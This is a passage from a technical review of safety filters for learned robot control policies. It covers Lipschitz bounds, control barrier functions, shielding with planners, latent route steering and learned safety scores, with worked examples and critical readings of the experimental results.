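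An engineer should therefore first calculate the slope the policy needs to stabilise the robot, resist disturbances and stop before an obstacle, then set the limit above that slope. If sensor errors still cause deviations larger than the clearance, tightening the limit may make the robot less safe. The robot needs a better sensor, a wider path or a filter that checks the trained policy's actions.

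## How can a margin block or correct a learned policy's actions?

A safety filter can accept or reject the policy's action, or it can change the action by the smallest amount that makes it safe. Suppose a robot is 10 cm from a wall and its policy commands it to move towards the wall at 50 cm per second. A filter that only accepts or rejects will stop the robot, while a correcting filter might let it continue at 20 cm per second. Both kinds need a margin because they judge the action with an imperfect model, an inexact sensor or a limited set of test cases.

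### Comparing an action with stored safe ones

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (December 2025) uses a filter that accepts or rejects a learned policy's actions. During training, a model predictive controller calculates which commands keep the system within its limits, and the policy chooses among them. The software stores each verified step as a state x̄, the command ū applied there and the next state x̄⁺, which met all the constraints.

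In use, the system is usually in a state x that isn't in the database. At every time step, the filter therefore works as follows:

1. Find several stored states near x.
2. Average their commands, with more weight on the nearer states, to obtain a command u.
3. For each neighbour, calculate how far the system's next state could lie from the neighbour's stored next state.
4. Compare this deviation with the distance from the stored next state to the edge of the safe set.
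5. Apply u if the deviation is no larger than that distance for every neighbour and every state variable. Otherwise, use a fallback.

The bound on the deviation of one state variable is

(1 + T · L_x) · |x − x̄| + T · L_u · |u − ū|,

where T is the length of the time step, and L_x and L_u are local Lipschitz constants of the equations of motion with respect to the state and the command. Take a robot with a time step of 0.1 seconds and both constants equal to 1. If it is 2 cm from a stored state and its speed command differs from the stored one by 10 cm per second, its next position is within 2.2 + 1 = 3.2 cm of the stored next position. The filter accepts the command if that position is 5 cm from the edge of the safe set and rejects it if the distance is 3 cm.

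The distance to the stored state restricts the robot even if the two commands are identical. In the example, this distance alone adds 2.2 cm to the bound. A denser database would shorten it, but for a system with five state variables, halving the spacing takes 32 times as many entries. The filter is also stricter than its bound requires. One neighbour that passes the test is enough to prove that the next state is safe, but a distant neighbour that fails can still cause an unnecessary rejection.

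The bound is too low in one respect. It compares the two next states under the same disturbance, but the current gust of wind may differ from the one in the stored simulation. A complete bound would add the largest effect that difference could have over one step.

The test system was a simulated flexible aircraft wing with a flap that had to counteract turbulence. The flap responded 8 milliseconds after each command. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted ten seconds, with random gusts in the first five. The table gives averages over all runs, except that the last column gives the median change in the flap command as a share of the largest permitted change:

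| Controller | Largest vertical displacement | Time to settle | Largest angle of attack | Change in flap command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 8.0 mm | 2.47 s | 2.28° | 0.62% |
| Learned policy alone | 8.1 mm | 3.77 s | 2.18° | 100% |
| Combined method with filter | 6.9 mm | 2.02 s | 1.73° | 3.43% |

The combined method reduced the largest displacement by about 14% compared with model predictive control, although the angle of attack took slightly longer to settle. These results are evidence for the controller as a whole, but they do not show what the filter contributed, because they include no counts of rejected commands, fallbacks or violated limits, and no trial of the same policy without the filter.

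The fallback is also a weak point. The paper suggests either using a cautious default command or retraining the policy for the current state. It says the fallback should rarely be needed, but retraining is hard to fit into a controller that issues a command every millisecond.

### Extending safety to neighbouring actions

A filter can also test the available actions directly. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) treats an action as safe only if the car can still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other vehicles do within their physical limits. The software looks for a fallback manoeuvre that achieves this, such as emergency braking or a simple evasive turn.

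It cannot test every possible acceleration, so it tests a sample and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest. Let r(a) be the smallest distance to an obstacle that the car would keep after action a in the worst case, using the best fallback it found. If r has a Lipschitz constant K, every action within r(a)/K of a is also safe. Geiger and Straehle prove that

K = α · max(1, β^T)

is large enough. Here α is the Lipschitz constant of the distance measure, β is that of the dynamics over one step and T is the number of steps.

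In their driving experiment, α was 2. With β = 1, if an action leaves 1 m to spare, all accelerations within 0.5 m/s² of it are guaranteed to be safe. With β = 1.1 and 20 steps, K is about 13.5, and the guarantee covers only accelerations within 0.07 m/s². The exponential growth that widens a tube also shrinks the set of actions that the filter can approve.

The software divides the possible actions into boxes and tests the centre of each. A box is safe if its centre has enough spare distance to cover the whole box. The filter leaves an action unchanged if it lies in a safe box and otherwise moves it into the nearest safe one. Another version tests the corners of each box instead. This requires additional assumptions about the dynamics, which the driving experiment met only roughly.

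When no complete box passes, even though individual safe actions exist, the car carries out the fallback manoeuvre it stored at the previous step. That manoeuvre is still safe because the earlier test allowed for everything the other vehicles could have done since. A car that starts with a safe action therefore has one throughout the analysed period.

### Training with the filter switched on

Adding a filter after training can lead the policy into situations it never learned to handle. Geiger and Straehle illustrate this with a driver who always keeps the same distance from the car in front. The learned policy occasionally gets too close and enters an unsafe state, but it has learned to recover from there. A filter added later blocks the unsafe state and leaves only the strip beside the road. The policy has no training data for returning from the strip, so the car stays there.

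If the car gets stuck with a small probability δ per step, the chance that it is stuck after t steps is about δt. Over a journey of T steps, it loses about δT²/2 steps on average, so doubling the length of the journey quadruples the loss.

Geiger and Straehle prove a general version of this result. Let ε measure how much the policy and the human demonstrator differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there, and let c be the largest possible cost of a step. If the filter is active during training, the policy's total cost differs from the demonstrator's by at most

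2εTc.

If engineers add the filter only afterwards, the difference can grow in proportion to εT²c until it is comparable to the cost of the whole journey. For ε = 0.001, T = 100 and c = 1, the linear bound is 0.2, while εT²c is 10 before it is multiplied by a constant factor.

The costs in this theorem measure poor imitation, and the two policies are equally safe. The comparison also assumes that training reaches the same ε with the filter as without it. That may be difficult because the filter makes the policy's output jump between boxes. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that such jumps can complicate training.

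They tested the method on highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic, using about 1,500 car trajectories from a straight section. The learned policy replaced one driver, while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the results for the more flexible of two policy types, with distances from the human driver's path measured over four seconds:

| Training method | Average distance | Final distance | Crashed or left the road |
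|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.44 | 1.22 | 11% |
| No filter, penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 1.50 | 11% |
| Filter added after training | 0.59 | 1.72 | 0% |
| Filter used throughout | 0.57 | 1.68 | 0% |

The filter prevented every crash, but the car strayed about 30% farther from the human's path than it did without the filter. Using the filter during training made little difference. An error that grows with the square of time may not become visible within four seconds.

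The test also ignored vehicles once they were behind the car. Geiger and Straehle justify this by arguing that the car would not be to blame if another hit it from behind. If they had also assumed the worst about those vehicles, most starting positions might have counted as unsafe. The 0% result therefore doesn't show that emergency braking is safe in dense traffic. The stationary taxis in Wuhan were hit from behind in such traffic.

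Their box method is practical only for a few command variables. The car had two, acceleration along the road and across it.

### The smallest safe change

A filter doesn't have to search through separate actions if it can calculate how a command affects safety. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method for this with cars in mind. It uses a barrier function h and describes the robot's motion by

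dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) · u,

where x is the state, u is the command, f is the motion without a command and g describes the command's effect. The barrier condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u ≥ −α(h(x)).

L_f h is the rate at which h would change without a command, and the command adds L_g h · u to that rate. (The L in both symbols denotes a derivative, not a Lipschitz constant.) The designer chooses α, an increasing function that is zero at zero. The condition allows h to fall quickly while it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero at the edge of the safe set.

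If the policy proposes the command u_π, the filter finds the command u that

minimises ½‖u − u_π‖², subject to the barrier condition.

The filter solves a *quadratic program*, which has a quadratic objective and linear conditions. A computer can do this quickly enough to repeat it while the robot moves. If the policy's action u_π already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the robot near the wall, let h be the distance to the wall in metres, u the speed towards it in metres per second, and α(h) = 2h. The barrier condition then becomes u ≤ 2h, which allows 1 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall and 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m. The filter doesn't change any movement the policy commands along the wall, whereas an accept-or-reject filter would have stopped both movements.

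The designer can adjust how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 2h, a robot moving at 50 cm per second starts to slow down 25 cm from the wall. With α(h) = 5h, it starts only 10 cm away but must brake 2.5 times as hard. Filters based on a set of safe states typically intervene only at the set's edge, so Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues turn such a set into a barrier function that lets the designer make the filter intervene earlier (*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, 2025).

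The quadratic program may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors or brakes, according to *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). For a fast car approaching a wall, the barrier function must therefore include the braking distance, so that the filter acts earlier. Even when the program has a solution at every step, the filter can bring the robot to rest in the wrong place, a problem analysed in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025).

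### When the robot misjudges its own state

The barrier condition requires the robot's exact state, but a robot with a camera has only an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a margin for the estimation error. Let x be the true state, x̂ the estimate and ε the largest possible distance between them. Moving all the terms of the barrier condition to one side gives c(x, u) ≥ 0, where

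c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u + α(h(x)).

The filter can only calculate c at the estimate x̂. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h(x)) as functions of the state. Then:

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − |c(x̂, u) − c(x, u)|

|c(x̂, u) − c(x, u)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂‖u‖ + L₃) · ‖x̂ − x‖

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − (L₁ + L₃ + L₂‖u‖) · ε

The robot is safe if the right side of the last line is at least zero. The filter therefore evaluates the ordinary barrier condition at the estimated state and subtracts (L₁ + L₃ + L₂‖u‖) · ε from the condition's left side.

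In the wall example, L₁ and L₂ are zero and L₃ is 2. If the distance estimate may be off by 5 cm, the speed limit at an estimated distance of 10 cm falls from 20 to 10 cm per second. The robot stops at an estimated distance of 5 cm, as if the wall were 5 cm closer.

The term L₂‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the robot's position. Suppose the robot has to steer around a post. Steering left increases its clearance if it is to the left of the post's centre but reduces the clearance if it is to the right. If the position estimate is too inaccurate to tell which side the robot is on, a strong command in either direction may cause a collision. In the formula, this happens when L₂ε is at least as large as ‖L_g h(x̂)‖. No command can then be proven to help, and the robot meets the condition only if its motion without a command is safe enough.

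Because the condition now includes the size of the command, the problem becomes a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. It is still convex, and standard software can solve it. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add slack to the condition so that a solution always exists. The controller then keeps working, but it may apply a command that violates the safety condition.

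The margin also indicates where the perception system needs more training data. In the error model that Dean and colleagues use, the estimate at a given state is off by at most

k · ρ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training images recorded within a distance ρ of that state, and k and σ are constants. If k · ρ is negligible, halving the error takes four times as many images. Engineers should therefore collect the most images where the barrier condition tolerates the least error.

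Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they shifted the measured tilt by 0.2, the ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The outcome was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that run, however, the largest error under the robust filter was 0.201, above the 0.2 it allowed for, so the proof did not strictly cover the result. The Lipschitz constants were also only estimates, taken from the steepest slopes between neighbouring grid points.

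*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines the margin with a backup controller. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and treats that state as safe if the simulated path avoids all unsafe states and ends where the backup controller can keep the robot safe. This makes it easier to find a region in which a safe command always exists. Because the filter checks the path only at discrete times, it adds a buffer like the one for gaps between waypoints, equal to half the time step multiplied by the highest speed and the barrier function's Lipschitz constant.

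Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway with a target speed of 1 metre per second and a position estimate that was off by 0.4 m. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set after three seconds, but the robust filter kept it inside. They also report a successful experiment on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

The robust condition assumes the largest error in the worst direction, so it can slow the robot more than necessary. An adaptive version of the margin is meant to avoid this. The size of the error may also be unknown, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes robust barrier functions that engineers can design without knowing it.

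### What happens after a rejection

After a filter rejects an action, the robot's progress depends on its fallback. In *model predictive shielding*, the filter simulates the policy's next action and checks whether a backup policy could then bring the robot to a safe stop. If not, the backup policy takes over. It usually brakes, even if the robot could have driven around the obstacle safely.

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept this test but changed the fallback. When an action is rejected, a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that leads towards the goal, considering only states from which the backup policy could still stop the robot safely. It scores each sequence by adding the reward collected along it to the learned policy's estimate of the reward that will follow. The robot carries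 out the first action and then repeats the test. If the planner finds nothing, the robot brakes as before, so the new fallback doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two fallbacks on 13 simulated tasks. In the hardest ones, the goal lay inside rotating circular walls, and the robot had to pass through a small gap in each. The table gives the average number of rejections per attempt and the average reward for five of the tasks. One type of robot could accelerate in any direction, while the other had two driven wheels:

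| Task and robot | Rejections, backup policy | Rejections, planner | Reward, backup policy | Reward, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One wall, any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick walls, any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick walls, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

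Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the average number of rejections fell 76%, from 90.4 to 21.3, and the average reward rose from 7.3 to 11.9. Banerjee and colleagues report an overall gain in reward of 29%. In the five tasks without moving obstacles, both methods averaged 0.0 rejections per attempt. Their rewards were equal in two of these tasks, and the backup policy earned slightly more in a third. In the other two, the planner earned much more (32.7 against 8.6, and 20.2 against −1.8).

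With two thick walls and a robot that could move in any direction, the backup policy kept pushing the robot back from the first gap. By the end of training, most of these robots could not get past the first wall. The planner found ways through the gap, and the learned policy was trained on those actions. The gains come from both a better fallback and a better policy, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

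Three other methods discouraged collisions during training but had no filter. All three earned negative rewards in every task with moving obstacles, because their policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. A hard filter with a good fallback therefore allowed more mobility than a strong penalty without a filter.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost by using the planner instead of the best possible action. With unlimited search, the bound shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned and γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the five steps used in the experiments reduce the bound by only about 5%, so the measured gains are better evidence for such a short plan than the theorem. A short search may also miss a detour that requires different behaviour from the start.

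After a rejection, planning averaged 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised software. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 40 cm in that time, so it would need faster software or more clearance. The method also assumes an exact model with no randomness. With a learned dynamics model, engineers would have to keep a tube clear around every simulated backup path, and a wider tube would leave the planner fewer actions to choose from.

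## Can a margin steer a policy to a different behaviour?

A filter that changes each action as little as possible keeps the robot close to the route its policy chose. Path-level filters do the same for a whole planned path, moving it out of obstacles before the robot sets off. This works if an obstacle only clips the path, but if it blocks the whole route, the robot needs a different one. A margin can help find that route if software can calculate how the margin changes from route to route.

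### Safe paths that stop short of the goal

Zhang and colleagues built a simple test of this problem for *Latent Barrier Steering*. A point has to travel from x = 0 to x = 10. The planner has learned four arcs from demonstrations, all starting and ending at height 0, with peaks at −3, −1, 1 and 3. A new block spans x = 3 to x = 7 and heights −5 to 2, so only the highest arc is still open.

If the planner picks the arc that peaks at −1, its path meets the block about 2.8 units below the upper edge. A filter that removes only the part of each step that leads into the block cancels the forward motion and keeps the sideways motion. The arc's sideways steps add up to zero, so the corrected path slides along the face of the block and ends at x = 3, safe but 7 units from the goal.

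*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) introduced one of the path-level filters in this test. With the block in place, 18% of the filter's paths reached the goal, and the average path ended 5.6 units from it. That average is roughly what we would expect if the other 82% stopped at the block.

A correction that moves each waypoint into free space separately can also break the path, because one waypoint may end up in front of a wall and the next one behind it. Yang and colleagues call this a local trap and detect it by an unusually large distance between neighbouring waypoints. SafeDiffuser, an older filter, corrects paths throughout their generation, which distorts them. SafeFlowMatcher corrects a path only after the planner has finished it. In SafeFlowMatcher's own maze test with two circular hazards, none of its 100 paths had a local trap, compared with 69% to 100% for three versions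 of SafeDiffuser. Path-level correction can therefore work well when the hazards leave the chosen route usable.

### Steering with a route code

*Latent Barrier Steering* first changes the route, then corrects the path. It needs a planner with a route code, a list of two or four numbers that determines which path the planner generates. *From Noise to Control* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) develops such a code for robot policies. During training, a network assigns a code to every demonstrated path. A penalty encourages the distance between two codes to match the difference between their paths, ignoring the robot's speed.

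The penalty makes the codes easier to search, because a small change in the code tends to change the path only a little. Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks where none of the demonstrated behaviours worked any more. The policy closed a drawer in 100% of trials with the penalty and about 12% without it. It picked up a cup in 82.5% of trials with the penalty and 62.5% without it. A code that could represent only the demonstrated behaviours failed every time.

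They also tested a real arm that had to open a drawer. It succeeded in all five trials in each of four scenes, while a standard policy managed five, three, one and two. For every changed scene, the robot received one new successful demonstration. *Latent Barrier Steering* needs no new demonstration, but it does need a barrier function that describes the new obstacle. It works as follows:

1. Generate a path from the current code and evaluate the barrier function at every waypoint.
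2. Combine these values into one score that depends mainly on the worst waypoint.
3. Change each number in the code slightly up and down, and calculate how the score responds.
4. Move the code so that the score rises.
5. Repeat until the score reaches zero, up to 20 times.
6. Correct any remaining violations with a path-level filter.

If z is the code, τₖ(z) is the k-th waypoint of its path, b is the barrier function and δ is the required margin, the score is

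m(z) = −(1/β) · log Σₖ exp(−β · (b(τₖ(z)) − δ)).

This is a *soft minimum*. Its slope changes smoothly when a different waypoint becomes the worst one, whereas the slope of an ordinary minimum would change abruptly. It is never higher than the true minimum, and with β = 10 and 51 waypoints, as in the smaller tests, it is at most 0.39 lower. A score of zero or more therefore means that every waypoint has the required margin, but the score can be slightly negative even when they all have it.

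Two Lipschitz constants limit how fast the score can change. If L_τ is the constant of the map from code to path and L_b is that of the barrier function, then

|m(z) − m(z′)| ≤ L_b · L_τ · ‖z − z′‖.

The soft minimum adds no factor, because it changes no more than the waypoint value that changes most. If the constants are moderate, a small step in the code therefore cannot make a path much worse.

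The bound limits how steep the score can be, but a score that doesn't respond to the code at all would also satisfy it. To prove that steering succeeds, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the slope stays above some positive number wherever the path is unsafe.

A quadratic program chooses each step, as in the barrier filters, but it adjusts the code instead of the robot's command. By default, the code drifts slowly towards the centre of the code space. The program adds the smallest change that makes a negative score m rise at a rate of at least √|m|. A score of −0.25 must therefore rise at a rate of at least 0.5, or about 0.05 per step, since each step counts as 0.1 units of time. In theory, 20 steps are enough to bring any starting score above −1 up to zero.

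Steering achieved somewhat less than this in practice. In the third obstacle layout of each test, Zhang and colleagues found that the median score rose from −1.03 to −0.08 for the moving point, from −0.21 to −0.006 for the hand of a robot arm and from −0.63 to −0.11 in the maze. The score was still negative in 84% to 90% of episodes. The theory assumes exact slopes and very small steps, and it does not account for the limits on the code, which were reached in every episode of the point test.

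Reducing the deficit without eliminating it still helps the path-level filter. The theoretical bound on the filter's correction effort grows with the remaining deficit to the power of 1.5, so reducing the deficit from 1.03 to 0.08 lowers the bound by a factor of about 46. The measured effort in the point test fell by a factor of 4.5.

### How often the paths reached the goal

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three path-level filters on the same three tasks. Each task had three obstacle layouts. The first left one demonstrated route open or almost open. The second required a route between the demonstrated ones. The third also required a correction that steering alone was not expected to provide. The table gives the share of episodes that reached the goal, with the share of safe paths for the unfiltered planner in brackets:

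| Task and layout | Unfiltered planner (safe) | SafeDiffuser | SafeFlow | SafeFlowMatcher | Latent Barrier Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, first | 100% (12%) | 10% | 18% | 18% | 100% |
| Point, second | 100% (0%) | 34% | 20% | 22% | 90% |
| Point, third | 100% (0%) | 0% | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| Arm, first | 100% (12%) | 0% | 16% | 14% | 100% |
| Arm, second | 100% (0%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
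| Arm, third | 100% (0%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Maze, first | 50% (0%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Maze, second | 50% (38%) | 7% | 25% | 18% | 90% |
| Maze, third | 50% (28%) | 7% | 38% | 53% | 93% |

All of the paths from *Latent Barrier Steering* were safe, as were 98% to 100% of those from the path-level filters, so the four methods differed little in collisions. But the path-level filters reached the goal in at most 53% of episodes, and never in the arm's second and third layouts. In those layouts, a wall stood between start and goal, with its near side 25 cm short of the goal. The filtered paths ended 25 to 28 cm from the goal on average, so they probably stopped at the wall. The steered paths ended 2 to 4 cm from the goal.

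The second layouts are the best evidence that steering can produce a new behaviour. In the point test, two blocks left a corridor one unit wide between heights of −0.5 and 0.5. All four demonstrated arcs ran into a block, so a successful arc had to be flatter than any in the training data. The third layout had a block that reached from −3.5 to 3.5. An arc of the demonstrated shape would have to peak at about 4.3 to clear it, but the highest demonstration peaked at 3. This layout had the lowest success rate.

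In the maze, steering did better than the unfiltered planner, which reached the goal in only half of the episodes. The maze's safety figures count only the added hazards. The evaluation cut off a path where it hit one of the maze's own walls, so such a collision could lower the share of goals reached but not the share of safe paths.

Each percentage comes from 50 episodes, or 60 in the maze, with the same start, goal and obstacles. Only the planner's random noise varied. Finding 50 safe paths out of 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% in that layout. Zhang and colleagues also designed every layout so that a usable route existed among or near the demonstrated ones, so the results don't indicate how often a robot would find a route past an arbitrary obstacle.

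### Choosing the path with the largest margin

A simpler alternative to steering is to generate many paths, keep the one with the best safety score and correct it. Another is to move the code uphill at every step, without limiting how much the score rises. Zhang and colleagues tried both in the third layouts. The table gives the share of episodes that reached the goal:

| Method | Point | Arm | Maze |
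|---|---|---|---|
| Path correction only | 4% | 0% | 53% |
| Steering only | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Best of 4 random paths, then correction | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Best of 16 random paths, then correction | 0% | 32% | 5% |
| Best of 64 random paths, then correction | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Plain uphill steps, then correction | 76% | 92% | 68% |
| Latent Barrier Steering | 82% | 98% | 93% |

Only 10% to 20% of the paths from steering alone were safe, although it looks best in this table. The other methods had safe paths in at least 90% of episodes. Both stages are needed because steering finds a usable route and the correction removes the remaining collisions.

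The arm's figures are not quite consistent. Its median score after steering was −0.006, and the required margin was 0.05. By the definition of the score, every waypoint in at least half of the episodes should have been outside the obstacles, yet only 10% of the paths counted as safe. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

More random paths did not reliably help, and in the maze they lowered the goal rate from 48% with four paths to 5% with 16 and 0% with 64. The score measures only the distance from danger, so a path that turns away from the hazards and never reaches the goal can score higher than one that passes safely between them. With more paths to choose from, the software is more likely to find such a path and select it.

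Plain uphill steps worked much better because they start from one route and change it gradually. But they keep moving toward a larger margin even when the score is already rising fast enough. The quadratic program in *Latent Barrier Steering* requires only a minimum rate of improvement and otherwise leaves the code unchanged. Its advantage was clear only in the maze, where it reached the goal in 56 of 60 episodes, compared with 41 for plain uphill steps. In the other two tests, the difference was three episodes out of 50.

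The comparison suggests treating a margin as a requirement to meet while the robot pursues its task. If the software maximises the margin instead, the robot may abandon its goal to keep more clearance than safety requires.

### From a planned path to a moving robot

The safety guarantee in *Latent Barrier Steering* comes from the final path correction, not from steering. Steering relies on an assumed Lipschitz condition on the learned planner. If that condition fails, the robot may not find a good route, but the final correction must still make the path safe.

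The guarantee covers only the waypoints of the planned path, so an engineer would have to add the tube's radius and the waypoint buffer to the required margin. In the point test, the waypoints were about 0.2 apart, which calls for a buffer of 0.1 if the barrier function is a distance, but the margin was 0.05. Even so, the evaluation found no collisions on the lines between waypoints.

For the arm, the planner checks only one point, at the hand. In the third layout, this point had to pass through a hole 16 cm wide and 10 cm high with a ball 6 cm across in the middle. That leaves 5 cm on either side of the ball and 2 cm above and below it. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the hand and the forearm would fit.

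Steering also takes time. A code with four numbers requires nine generated paths per step, or up to 180 in 20 steps. On average, steering added 0.35 to 1.8 seconds in the point test, 0.8 to 1.55 seconds for the arm and 3.8 to 4.5 seconds in the maze. This delay occurs once, before the robot sets off. If an obstacle appeared on the way, the robot would need to stop first or use a faster filter in the meantime.

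The search may also depend on where it starts. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues fitted a code to a new demonstration of closing a drawer, starting from the code their network suggested gave 100% success after 100 steps, compared with 2.5% from a random code. *Latent Barrier Steering* also starts from a suggested code, and a poor suggestion could leave it near a route that small changes cannot fix.

### Climbing a learned safety score

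A robot can also use a score to correct its actions while it moves. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) did this for a robot arm that picks up objects, guided by a camera on its wrist. They call an action safe if the learned policy is likely to complete the task afterwards. Their score doesn't measure distance to people or obstacles, so an arm could have a high score and still hit something on its way to the object.

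The score for a single moment combines three measures, each between 0 and 1: how well the camera sees the object, how closely the image resembles the training images and how well the gripper lines up for a grasp. A small network sets their weights, because a gripper closing around an object inevitably blocks the camera's view of it. The method recognised all 152 successful runs in one test as safe with learned weights, but none of them with equal weights.

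A good score now doesn't rule out a failure later. Ahmed and Begum therefore train a second network to predict the lowest score on the rest of the run:

Q(s, a) = min( h(s, a), γ · Q(s⁺, π(s⁺)) ).

Here h is the score for state s and action a, s⁺ is the next state, π is the learned policy and γ is 0.99. If h is 0.4 now, 0.3 at the next step and −0.2 at the step after, Q is already about −0.2, so the arm can react before the failure occurs.

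Training this network requires examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a real arm. Ahmed and Begum instead built a digital copy of the scene from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed.

When Q is negative, the filter changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest:

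a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q/‖∇Q‖.

The correction stops when Q reaches zero or after ten steps. The arm then carries out an action near the one its policy proposed, so the correction is local. Unlike *Latent Barrier Steering*, it doesn't search for another complete route.

### Why a Lipschitz limit is not enough

Ahmed and Begum limit the Lipschitz constant of Q to 2.5 so that a small error in the image cannot change the score suddenly. If Q is 0.25, the combined change in state and action must then be at least 0.1, in the network's units, before Q can become negative.

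The limit of 2.5 has weak support. Ahmed and Begum tested 10,000 random pairs and found a largest slope of 2.31, but sampling can miss steeper places. The described design should give a limit of 1, because every layer has a target norm of 1 and the activation's slope never exceeds 1. The measured slope of 2.31 means the real network differs from this description.

A low Lipschitz constant also doesn't help the filter find a better action. A flat score has a constant of zero, but it gives no direction to climb. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a training term that shapes the score like a hill around each successful action. They tested its effect from 200 unsafe simulated states:

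| Training of the score | Average slope | States recovered | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lipschitz limit, no hill shape | 0.036 | 20% | 170 |
| Lipschitz limit only | 0.041 | 35% | 67 |
| Lipschitz limit and hill shape | 0.802 | 100% | 2 |

Most of the improvement came from the hill shape. A comparison with a learned barrier function supports this. That function distinguished safe from unsafe states almost perfectly, but it was nearly flat in 97.4% of the unsafe states, and climbing it led to a safe action only 6.9% of the time. However, the comparison used *TAIL-Safe*'s own score to decide whether an action was safe, which favours *TAIL-Safe*.

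The proof that each step raises the score has a gap, because it uses a limit on how fast Q changes where it needs a limit on how fast the slope of Q changes. For example, the score −|a| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and peaks at a = 0. A step of 0.05 from a = 0.01 towards the peak overshoots to a = −0.04 and lowers the score from −0.01 to −0.04. *TAIL-Safe* uses a smooth activation, which avoids such a sharp peak, but the safe step size then depends on a constant that the proof does not establish.

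### Results on a real arm

Ahmed and Begum tested a Franka arm on two tasks, picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and putting an object into a bowl. They moved and turned the objects within the same limits as in training:

| Task on the real arm | Success without filter | Success with filter | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet | 25% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Placing an object in a bowl | 20% | 100% | 0.85 |

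Each condition had 50 runs. The filter also made the runs about 15% shorter, so in these tests the corrections improved both success and mobility. The improvement in success is far too large to be due to chance. However, 25% of 50 runs is 12.5, so either that percentage or the number of runs must be slightly wrong. As with the planned paths, 50 successes out of 50 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

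The filter failed outside the conditions it was trained for. Its predictions became unreliable when objects were more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from their usual positions. When the arm started in a very unusual position, there was no safe action nearby to move towards. The digital copy also overestimated success in contact, predicting that 8% of the grasps that failed in reality would succeed. Requiring a higher score could offset some of this error, but the arm would then reject more actions that would have worked.

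The amount of warning is also unclear. Ahmed and Begum report that the filter detects a failure 410 milliseconds in advance in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. The arm receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so 410 milliseconds leaves time for about eight corrected actions, while 23 milliseconds may not leave time for one.

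## When does a safety margin stop a robot that has a safe path?

A robot can deadlock for three reasons. The margins around obstacles may close a gap that the robot would fit through. The safety condition may require stronger commands than the motors can deliver. Or the safety filter may cancel the command that leads to the goal. A smaller margin reopens a closed gap, but it does not always help with the other two problems.

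### The margins close the gap

A robot in the middle of a gap has half of the spare width on each side, so it can pass only if

margin < (width of gap − width of robot)/2.

In the earlier example of a 0.6 m robot at a 0.9 m door, the limit is 0.15 m. If each step adds 0.01 m of new error, the tube's radius exceeds this limit at step 10 for L = 1.1 and at step 16 for L = 1. For L = 0.9 it never does, because it stays below 0.1 m.

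A robot that needs 12 steps to get through the door therefore finds a permissible path with L = 1 but none with L = 1.1. With L = 1.1, it might find one if it drove closer and planned again from its measured position, because the tube would then start from zero. But it never gets that close if it stops as soon as its planner finds no path.

The formula uses the width that the robot presents to the door. If the robot is 0.9 m long and approaches at an angle of 10 degrees, it takes up about 0.75 m of the door's width, and the limit falls from 0.15 m to about 0.08 m.

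### No permitted command is left

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs 1 m to stop, so it can still avoid an obstacle 1.2 m ahead. With a safety margin of 0.3 m, it has only 0.9 m left, and stopping within that distance would take 2.2 m/s². The filter's quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot 0.2 m short of the obstacle. From there the robot could back up and drive around the obstacle.

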